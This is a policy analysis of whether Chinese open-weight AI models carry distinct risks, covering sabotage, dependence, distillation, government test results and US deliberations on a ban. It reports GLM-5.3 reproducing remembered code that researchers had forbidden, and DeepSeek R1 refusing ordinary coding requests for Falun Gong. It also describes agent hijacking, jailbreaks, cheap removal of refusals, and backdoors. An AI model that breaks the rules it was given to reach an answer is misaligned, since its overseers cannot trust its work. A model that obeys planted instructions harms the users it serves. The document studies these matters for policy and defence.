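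A model's country of origin matters only for the risk that its developer deliberately sabotages it, and that risk depends more on motive than on the type of regime. Democracies have sabotaged products too. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and sold rigged machines to governments around the world, including some allies. An Emirati agency could probably force a company to plant a backdoor as easily as a Chinese one could, but it would have less to gain from sabotaging American customers.

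Slanted answers depend more on regime type. Chinese regulations require companies that offer chatbots to the public to keep to the party's line. Emirati developers also work under laws against insulting the country's rulers. French and American models reflect their developers' choices too, and in July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality, but the order left companies free to sell other models to everyone else. How much slant matters depends on the use. It could do harm in a history tutor, but summarizing complaints about holiday lets will seldom raise political questions such as Taiwan's status.

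Both worries also apply to closed models. A self-hosted model stays the same after the download, so its owner can test the exact file and retrain it. The developer of a closed model can change it at any time or serve different versions to different customers. Self-hosting doesn't guarantee safety, though, because security teams struggle to find a backdoor without knowing what triggers it.

### Cheap adoption and later dependence

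The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, made the dependence argument in a joint report published on November 20, 2026. They say Chinese developers offer models at a loss with state support, then impose harsher terms once foreign companies have built on them. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described the approach as combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They also cite new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

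This works only if customers would find it hard to leave and the supplier still has something to withhold. A supplier can't take back a model that customers have already downloaded, but it can withhold the next version or attach worse terms to it, which matters because models go out of date within months. Bot Mutiny reports that the food delivery company DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. DoorDash had an obvious reason to play down its dependence in front of Congress. Even so, needing six months to switch would inconvenience a customer, not prevent it from leaving.

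The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues more broadly that widespread adoption of Chinese models gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage and embeds its ideology and security flaws abroad, "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger" (CNAS 2026). A country can gain influence without intending to, as when programmers everywhere adopt its conventions. But leverage is dangerous only if someone might use it, and there are limited ways to use it through a downloaded file.

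The clearest recent case of a government cutting off a model came on June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department imposed an export-control order over cyber risks and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline worldwide for 18 days. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* calls this a "kill switch" that undermines Washington's hope that other countries will adopt American AI. During the outage, a hospital in Lyon that relied on one of those closed models was more exposed to a cutoff by Washington than a hospital running its own copy of Qwen was to one by Beijing.

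A model from any country can create dependence, and closed models create more of it than open ones. The claim that a supplier's government will exploit that dependence assumes that the two countries are rivals. An authoritarian government may face fewer obstacles to interrupting supply, but the American order shows that a democracy can also do it quickly.

Fedasiuk adds an economic version of the argument. If free Chinese models are good enough for most purposes, customers will pay less for the best American ones, and American companies may earn less than they expected from the hundreds of billions of dollars they have spent on data centers. Free models from Mistral or Meta would hurt the closed developers just as much, though Americans might mind less about losing to a French company.

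### How far the Huawei comparison goes

Garbarino and Moolenaar compare Chinese models with equipment from the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about both companies in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen fear that AI models will spread in the same way before officials react.

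The commercial part of the comparison holds up well. Businesses again have good reasons to choose the Chinese product, and its price doesn't reflect any risk to the rest of the country. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, says companies will "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". He overstates the point, since Airbnb chose to run Qwen on American infrastructure, but the incentive he describes exists.

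The technical part is weaker. Telecommunications equipment carries other people's calls and data, and its maker usually supplies software updates for years after the sale. Those updates give the maker, or a government that controls it, chances to spy or cause damage. Williams adds that fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks run largely on software and spread their functions over many routers, so operators have fewer central points where they can inspect traffic. But a model file on a company's own server receives no updates from its developer, and it can't send anything out unless the surrounding software gives it network access.

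That last condition is becoming more important because companies increasingly use models as agents that read email, run programs and browse the web. A hidden behaviour in such an agent could do damage from inside the network without further contact with the developer. The Huawei comparison therefore works for sabotage planted in advance, but poorly for spying through a connection that the vendor keeps open, unless the customer uses the Chinese company's own service.

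The chairmen recognize that a model file differs from equipment, but they think this makes matters worse because people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products. Composer 2, the main model in Anysphere's Cursor programming tool, is a good example. Anysphere built it on a base model from Moonshot, and the public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the base model. A model file is harder to trace than a radio on a mast, but once found it is usually easier to replace because no crew has to climb a mast to do it.

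Fedasiuk draws a different lesson from Huawei. He argues that restrictions did not make American alternatives attractive to countries that chose equipment by price, so the United States needs to offer cheap models of its own.

### Dangerous abilities that nobody can recall

The argument about irreversibility does not depend on the developer's nationality. It holds that a sufficiently capable model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, that users of open weights can remove the safeguards, and that the developer cannot withdraw the files after release. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to the chairmen, lowering one Chinese model's refusal rate for dangerous requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6% cost $4,400. A person with the same skills could do similar work on an American or French model.

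The chairmen cite South Korea, where an attacker breached several financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for probing computer defences, powered by a DeepSeek model. If the tool had used an equally capable model from Mistral or OpenAI, the institutions would have been no safer.

Of the six arguments, only this one mainly concerns open weights, because the developer of a closed model can still cut off a criminal unless somebody steals the weights. The developer's nationality matters when governments look for a remedy. The US government can order an American company to test a model before release and can ask the French or Emirati government to do the same, but it has much less influence over the Chinese government. Fedasiuk also says that Chinese developers build weaker safeguards than American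 developers do. That complaint is about firms' conduct and would apply to a careless developer anywhere.

### Models built by illicit distillation

On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies said that distillation itself is a legitimate technique, but they objected to the misuse of accounts, the use of intermediary servers to hide who was querying the models, and efforts to get around the American companies' controls.

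The complaint is about how the firms behaved. Anthropic would have the same grievance if Mistral had opened thousands of false accounts to copy Claude, and an American startup that did so would be breaking the same terms of service. The agencies added that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. If so, the state's involvement would affect the remedy, because an American company can sue a French competitor with some hope of winning, but can expect little help from a Chinese court against a firm that Beijing wants to succeed.

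If distilling a model was wrong, it remains wrong whether the resulting model is open or closed, but that choice affects who benefits. A closed copy mainly benefits the company that made it, while an open one benefits everyone, including American businesses. Just Security notes that distillation can also weaken a model's safeguards, and publishing such a model would spread that weakness. It adds that outsiders can't easily measure how much ability a distillation campaign yields, so evidence of misconduct doesn't show that distillation accounts for most of a Chinese model's ability.

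### Military and repressive power

The last argument is that advanced AI could give an authoritarian government a decisive military advantage or near-total control of its own people. The fear of repression depends on how a country is governed. Williams describes the phone scanners, facial-recognition cameras and biometric databases that China has used against Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and a similar fear would be reasonable in any country where courts and voters cannot restrain the police, including the UAE. Whether people fear military defeat depends on which countries they see as rivals. Few people in Washington would worry about a French lead in military AI, but Chinese generals have good reason to fear an American one, even though the United States is a democracy.

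Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, separated this argument from the one about irreversible release in a statement on July 27, 2026. Anthropic published the statement after reports that American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. His main fear is that authoritarian governments, "not solely the Chinese Communist Party", will build stronger models than the United States and use them for permanent military superiority or deep repression. He calls it "irrelevant" whether they publish the weights. The most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese laboratory trained in secret and gave only to the army and the security ministry.

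His secondary fear is that someone will use a powerful model for a cyber or biological attack, or that the model will have goals its developers did not intend. Open weights may raise these risks, but here, he writes, "it does not matter whether they come from China or anywhere else". Banning American companies from using Chinese models would address neither fear, because it would not take any model away from the Chinese army, and legitimate American businesses are unlikely to plan such attacks.

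Amodei is less careful with the two labels. As evidence for his main fear, he quotes Vice President Vance on "authoritarian regimes" and an American intelligence assessment on the progress of "other global powers". Vance's phrase covers the UAE but not France, while the assessment's could cover any strong competitor, even a democratic one. Amodei fears a government that is both authoritarian and ahead of the United States, and today China is the only serious candidate.

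The ambiguity matters for his remedies. Amodei wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips to China, but later describes the aim as keeping them "out of authoritarian hands". If the reason is regime type, the UAE should not get them either, but if it is rivalry, selling them to Abu Dhabi could be sensible, provided they stay there. His proposal to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, easily passes the substitution test. So does his call to act against industrial-scale distillation, as long as the action covers every company that does it. That measure would also protect Anthropic's products, which is a reason to check the argument closely but not to reject it.

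Amodei draws both distinctions slightly too sharply. Open release can matter for repression, because a police force that could never train a strong model may be able to download one. American open weights can also reach the Chinese army, as the Llama papers showed. And nationality matters for misuse, because it affects who can make developers run safety tests. Amodei accepts this when he writes that testing would have to be global and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part.

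### Openness as a national trait

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, also objects to treating open release as Chinese and closed release as democratic. It calls the two approaches "choices made in engineering and distribution, not national allegiances". Much of the internet runs on Linux, an open-source operating system that American companies helped build, and nobody regards Linux as a concession to a foreign power.

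Publishing weights doesn't necessarily serve China just because Chinese companies do it. Meta, Mistral and the Falcon developers have done it too, and Chinese companies may stop if Beijing restricts access to their best models. But publishing weights can also be a government's strategy. The House chairmen point out that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". That helps explain why Beijing supports publication, but it isn't evidence of what a particular model file will do on someone's server.

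R Street's objection doesn't affect the argument that releasing a model can't be undone. The institute accepts that open models carry risks, but argues that restricting one model doesn't prevent people from getting the same ability from another. After Anthropic limited access to Mythos because it was good at finding security flaws, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle achieved comparable results on the same software with older open-weight models. R Street takes this as a reason not to restrict open models. It is also evidence for the worry about releasing them, since the firms could do this only because other developers had already published the weights.

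## What do tests of Chinese models show?

In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek published R1, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party made four claims about the company:

- DeepSeek's app sends Americans' data to China through systems connected to China Mobile, a state-owned carrier that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company.
- The model covertly alters its answers to suit the party, as Chinese law requires.
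- DeepSeek very probably built the model by unlawfully distilling American ones.
- The model appears to run on Nvidia chips that need an American licence for export to China.

Only the claim about altered answers can be tested by running the model, and CAISI has since done that. Further accusations of distillation have followed, including one from three American security agencies, but the account records behind them are private. The claims about data and chips concern the company rather than its model files, and CAISI's published evaluations do not cover them. The committee conceded that nobody had confirmed how much data passed through China Mobile. Its evidence on chips included an estimate by the analytics firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips. Half were H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules. Nvidia could sell them to China without a licence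 until that same month, so owning them is not evidence of smuggling.

The Chinese models in these tests are open-weight, while most of the American models tested beside them are closed and run behind filters that their developers operate. A Chinese model may do worse because it is open, because it is older or weaker, because its developer took less care, or because of something about China. To separate these explanations, testers have to run the same test on Western open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss or Mistral's models, but few have done so.

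### Where the "12 times" figure comes from

CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) says that agents based on DeepSeek are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than "their U.S. counterparts", a figure that appears often in the American debate. *Red Lines* cites an evaluation that CAISI published in September 2025.

CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, a May 2025 update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. Some of its tests measured agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read while working, such as an email or a web page. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that these attacks succeeded against agents built on R1-0528 about 12 times as often, on average,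 as against "evaluated U.S. frontier models". In CAISI's simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

CNAS applied a result about one model, R1-0528, to DeepSeek's models in general, and replaced "frontier models" with American models as a whole. By June 2026 R1-0528 was a year old and DeepSeek had moved on to V4. The choice of R1-0528 did favor DeepSeek, since it was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. A ratio of 12 also doesn't show how high the danger is, because it could come from rates of 12% and 1% or 60% and 5%.

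CAISI's study included the open-weight model gpt-oss, but NIST's announcement does not specify whether it was one of the "frontier models" in the hijacking test, so it is unclear whether the comparison group included an open-weight model. The same uncertainty applies to the result for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model answers requests it was trained to refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American reference models answered 8%. The hijacking and jailbreak gaps are both large enough to matter to a business choosing between these products in 2025, but they do not show why DeepSeek did worse.

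Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the evaluation showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", although DeepSeek's were the only foreign models CAISI had tested.

Nine months later a different Chinese model did far better. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and used whichever worked best in each situation. None hijacked GLM-5.2. In a harder test, software kept generating new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models did, though not as long as the American closed ones. So a model can be Chinese and open-weight without being easy to hijack.

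In CAISI's tests of its safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when the testers used a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack on a software flaw with no stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American models.

In these safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American closed models with their developers' filters on and the Chinese models with no added filters. This fairly reflects what each user gets, since someone who self-hosts an open-weight model, whether GLM-5.2 or a Western model such as Mistral's, gets no filter unless they install one. CAISI names no Western open-weight model in its security and safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, so the results cannot separate the effect of Chinese origin from the effect of openness.

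CNAS says some risks come with any capable model that lacks safeguards, but the most significant ones are "products of the political system" behind Chinese models. CAISI's evidence does not establish that the political system is the source of the hijacking and jailbreak risks. CNAS also says Chinese models create espionage weaknesses that China's security services are "uniquely positioned to exploit", but anyone who can email an agent running R1-0528 could exploit the weakness CAISI measured in that model.

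### Kimi K3 and the ability to attack networks

A model that resists hijacking can still help its own user cause harm. In July 2026, before Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K3, the American and British testing bodies jointly examined how much the model could help an attacker. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two main tests.

The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and scores how far it gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark earlier that month, so a difference of a few points means little. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, which is running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The strongest models reached it for 20 of the 41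 flaws on average.

In the second test, The Last Ones, a model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it a way in. They also noted that the test network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that its designers built in a route for the attack.

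Kimi K3's safeguards stopped none of this. The testers switched off the developers' filters on the American models to measure their full ability, so those models' scores do not show what an ordinary customer could get from them.

A Western open-weight model was again missing. This matters less here, because a comparison is needed only to show that the problem is specific to Chinese models, not that Kimi K3 can attack a weak network. The closest comparison is from 2025, when CAISI ran gpt-oss and several Chinese models on the same cyber benchmarks. On CVE-Bench, gpt-oss scored 42.2, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking 50.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 36.7. On Cybench, gpt-oss scored 49.5 and the two Chinese models 40.0 each. An American company had thus already released a model about as capable of cyberattacks as those of its Chinese competitors. The Chinese models have improved a great deal since.

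### How far open models trail closed ones

It helps people who defend computer networks to know how long they have before anyone can download a model that can attack as well as today's best. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also published in July 2026 by the British institute AISI, estimates this by finding the closed models that matched each open one and counting the months between their releases.

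On 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated the gap between open and closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

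The headline range makes DeepSeek look slightly better than it is. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model released seven months earlier that was not at the frontier even then. AISI treats the network simulations as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer simulations. It also warns that the estimate does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

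Other estimates of the lag are somewhat longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines several cyber benchmarks. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models in overall ability. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing any results, and V4 did worse on some that DeepSeek had left out of its technical report. Outside testing is useful because developers everywhere prefer to publish their better scores.

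The open models were also cheaper. AISI estimated that, at the developers' list prices, one full run of the network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Attackers and defenders with little money can therefore afford many more attempts with the open models.

Both open models in AISI's study are Chinese because AISI chose the open models most likely to lead in cyber ability. AISI attributes the risk to the models' openness and does not discuss the developers' nationality.

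### GLM-5.3

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring only work where someone runs them, and critics told Baptista and Chen that such protections are harder to enforce once people can download and alter the model.

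In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3's protections were weak. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, but that defenders can use it too. They also cited CAISI's September 17 assessment, which ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

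Anthropic sells a competing product, so its results need outside confirmation, and outside testing has confirmed part of this one. The security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen attack scenarios, each with several interdependent stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Closed models had begun to show the same progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

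GLM-5.3's strength remains uncertain. Fasano and colleagues liken its ability to build complete attacks to that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, but Barry's estimate would put it level with the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. It is also unclear whether a Western open-weight model would have resisted Anthropic's techniques any better, because Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 with safeguarded Claude models, which are closed and come from a different developer and country.

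Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 cheats. When asked to find flaws that the researchers had planted in open-source code, the model drew on code it remembered from training in roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined. No rule forbade this, and Irregular had seen closed models do it too. In separate tests, the model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even though the researchers had explicitly prohibited it. That should worry operators who plan to give GLM-5.3 access to real systems, but a habit of breaking rules to get the right answer suggests a mistake in how the developer rewarded the model during training, and any developer can make that mistake.

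### Censorship and state narratives

The case that a model's origin matters is much stronger for political answers. The select committee cited a report that DeepSeek's chatbot altered or suppressed its answers on sensitive topics in 85% of cases. That figure is for the chatbot, which has a filter that can erase a reply before the user sees it, in addition to any slant in the model itself. People who host the model themselves avoid the filter, but any slant in the model remains.

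CAISI uses a narrower test, which asks politically sensitive questions and counts how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points the answers agree with. In September 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American reference models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1.

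That December, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions. When the model was asked in Chinese, its answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points, compared with 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. These scores cannot be compared with the earlier ones because the questions had changed.

The difference between languages has two possible causes. Moonshot may have trained the model to be more careful in Chinese, the language in which Chinese regulators are most likely to test it. Or the model may have absorbed more of the party's views from Chinese text, in which case an American model trained on the same text would share some of them. CAISI put the same questions to GPT-5, which helps to distinguish between these explanations. GPT-5 is closed, but there is no obvious reason why publishing a model's weights would change its answers about Taiwan, so the lack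 of a Western open-weight model is a smaller flaw here than in the security tests. Chinese law also helps explain the model's answers, since it requires public chatbots to keep to the party's line. CAISI's benchmark cannot show whether American models repeat Washington's views in a similar way, because it only tests for Beijing's.

CNAS goes further and says that ideological alignment with the party "is deepening with every new model". CAISI's results up to the end of 2025 do not fit this claim. In December, R1-0528 from May was still the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, although it had since tested V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi K2 Thinking was less censored in English.

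One study of foreign-policy advice, *Hawkish AI?* by Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan, did include a Western open-weight model. It tested how models responded to more than 400 international crises. DeepSeek's model tended to favour escalation, and did so more than models such as GPT-4o. But its preferences resembled those of Google's Gemini, Meta's small open-weight Llama and Alibaba's Qwen2. Had the researchers compared DeepSeek only with GPT-4o, they might have concluded that Chinese AI is unusually hawkish.

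### Insecure code and deliberate backdoors

In November 2025, the American security firm CrowdStrike tested whether politically sensitive details about who wanted a program made DeepSeek R1 write less secure code. About 19% of the programs had serious security flaws when the request contained nothing politically sensitive, compared with about 27% when the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused about 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while the Western open-weight models in the study almost always wrote it.

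This is the right kind of comparison, and it makes the refusals hard to attribute to openness. But the study covers a model from early 2025, and CAISI's assessments of Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2 include no similar test, so it is unclear whether newer Chinese models behave this way.

CrowdStrike suggested that training a model to follow the party's line might teach it to treat certain names as bad, and that this could affect unrelated work such as programming. It did not conclude that DeepSeek had planted the flaws. A Tibetan organisation would get somewhat worse code either way, but the explanation matters for the backdoor argument because an intelligence agency needs to know where a flaw will be, and it could rely little on flaws that nobody chose.

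None of these evaluations found a deliberate backdoor in a Chinese model, but this is only mildly reassuring. Hijacking and jailbreak tests measure how a model responds to outsiders' tricks, and a model could pass them all and still contain a hidden behaviour that its developer trained into it. The same is true of every American and French model, and the public evidence for a deliberate backdoor is currently no stronger for Chinese models than for those.

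### The evidence on distillation

OpenAI told the select committee in 2025 that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and had also used those models to grade answers and filter training data. Later that year, the journal Nature published DeepSeek's paper on R1. DeepSeek told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though the web pages used to train the underlying model would have contained some AI-written text. This denial does not address the claims about grading and filtering.

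Anthropic published a more detailed report in February 2026, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek, the company that American politicians mention most.

In their September 8 advisory, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to those three. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* reports that, according to the agencies, the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024 from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. The companies spread their requests over the developers' own services, cloud providers and intermediaries so that no single American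 firm would see the whole pattern. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of targeting Anthropic's Fable model in particular.

The two accounts are consistent in scale. If an average exchange ran to a thousand tokens, Anthropic's 16 million exchanges would total 16 billion tokens. Developers train large models on more than ten trillion tokens, so the copied material would be a tiny part of the total. It could still matter a lot, because a fairly small number of excellent worked examples can teach a model how to reason or use tools.

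Outsiders have tried to detect distillation by testing the models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8". Graphistry had found that GLM-5.2's answers matched those of the two American models unusually closely. DIGIT notes that this pattern is consistent with distillation but does not establish that anyone did it without permission. Models trained on similar text can also give similar answers. Z.ai did not respond to Axios and has neither confirmed nor denied the suggestion.

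How much the Chinese companies gained from distillation is less clear than whether they did it. A White House memorandum of April 23, 2026 said that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. DeepSeek V4's weaker scores on tests that its developer had not reported fit that description, but they would also fit ordinary selective reporting. A blog post, *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, disputes the memorandum. It reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.1, which was allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6, did better than Opus 4.6 on the blogger's private test of finding and exploiting real security flaws. That is a single unpublished test, but if the result is right, copying Opus 4.6 cannot fully explain GLM-5.1's ability.

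## What happened when Washington considered barring Chinese open models?

In 2025 officials in the Trump administration considered at least four ways of keeping Chinese open-weight models out of American companies, and adopted none of them. They considered the idea again in July 2026, after Moonshot launched a much stronger model, and again did not act. Almost everyone in these disputes agreed that the United States had to stay ahead of China, which suggests that this belief alone was not enough to bring about restrictions.

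### The measures of 2025

The plans became public a year later, when two anonymous sources close to the administration described them to Axios for *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*.

- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List. Americans need a licence to send controlled goods or technology to an organisation on this list.
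- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber director's office considered issuing a warning about Chinese laboratories. It would not have bound anyone, but few corporate lawyers would have ignored it.
- The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach.
- In the summer, the Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have turned its powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open-weight models.

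Axios probably exaggerates in describing an Entity List designation as effectively cutting off American access without a licence. The list governs what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it. Z.ai was already on the list in July 2026, when Hugging Face used one of its models to investigate a break-in, and the American coding tools Cursor and Windsurf had also integrated Z.ai models. A designation might still deter cautious customers.

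The liability order would have come close to a ban, though it looks like a mild condition. Nobody can yet guarantee that a model contains no backdoor, so no careful company could have met the terms. Nobody could have given that guarantee for models from Mistral or Meta either, but the order would have covered only Chinese models.

According to Axios, officials who did not want regulation to stifle innovation killed all four measures. The only official it names is Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had left by July 2026. Each measure would have given Washington more say over the software that private companies run, so officials could object without thinking well of Chinese models.

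The public had little evidence for judging the proposals. CAISI did not publish its comparison of DeepSeek with American models until September 2025. A former State Department official writes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that the government's testers had examined R1 within a week of its release, but that the Commerce Department then held the results for months because its leaders were indecisive.

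### DeepSeek and the frozen list

In June 2026, Reuters reported a different explanation in the Miami Herald's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*. It said that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but that the administration had not published the additions because it was trying to avoid more tension with Beijing. Tom's Hardware links the delay specifically to the approach of President Trump's three-day state visit to China.

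The committee acted after a senior State Department official said that DeepSeek had supported Chinese military and intelligence operations. If true, that would justify listing the company even if it had never published a model, so the case for listing it had little to do with open weights.

Axios and Reuters give different reasons for the same inaction, and both rely on unnamed people. The diplomatic explanation fits the period after October 2025 better. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) shows that the Commerce Department added organisations every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but added none between October 2025 and June 26, 2026. Officials worried about AI regulation had no reason to protect a memory-chip maker or the kind of smugglers supplying Russia and Iran that the department used to list. StratNews Global, drawing on Reuters, reports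 that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, had been reluctant to expand the list since late 2025 because he feared worsening relations with China. But the department was still adding names earlier in 2025, so the deregulators may well have stopped the first attempt to list AI laboratories.

Either way, the government's committee had judged DeepSeek a security risk, but the administration put a trade relationship first. In the terms of securitization theory, officials argued within the government that DeepSeek was a threat, but they did not obtain an exceptional measure, or even a routine one.

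### Kimi K3 revives the idea

On July 16, 2026, Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less to use than comparable American models. Within days, officials were discussing restrictions again. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* lists the ideas in circulation:

- a declaration of national emergency that would allow the president to restrict transactions involving Chinese models
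- export controls, which the essay calls a "puzzling" way to limit what Americans obtain from abroad
- a ban on Chinese models in government systems
- warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators
- compulsory disclosure by companies that use the models
- informal pressure, including summonses before hostile congressional committees.

Moonshot did not publish K3's weights until July 27, eleven days into the debate over open-weight models. Until then, Americans could use K3 only by sending their data to a Chinese company, so the argument about data applied in full. Publishing the weights weakened that argument but strengthened the one about irreversible release.

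Axios thought a ban was more likely than in 2025 because Krishnan and others had left, security hawks had become more vocal and Chinese models had improved. But a person familiar with the discussions expected something "slower and more durable" than a ban. Procurement rules, threats of an Entity List designation and public pressure could persuade American companies to drop Chinese models without a law forbidding them.

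The weekend after the launch, David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, shifted the blame to the leading closed laboratories. He wrote that they were "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue" and wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. An anonymous source close to the administration similarly told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies brought officials an idea for banning open-source models.

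The charge is plausible, since OpenAI and Anthropic would gain customers if Chinese models disappeared, but the public record only partly supports it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, said he had not taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models, and OpenAI later signed an industry letter in favour of open weights. Anthropic did not sign. It said it opposed a blanket ban on open-weight models, and Amodei said in a July 27 statement that a model's country of origin was irrelevant to misuse, but the company also wanted action against distillation that would fall mainly on its Chinese competitors. Sacks did not need to show that Chinese models were safe, because he had shifted the argument from China to monopoly, and in those terms a ban looked like a favour to two rich companies.

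### A letter about America that leaves out China

The industry responded on July 24 with an open letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Just Security counted 179 companies as signatories before OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined. By August 3, the total had passed 270.

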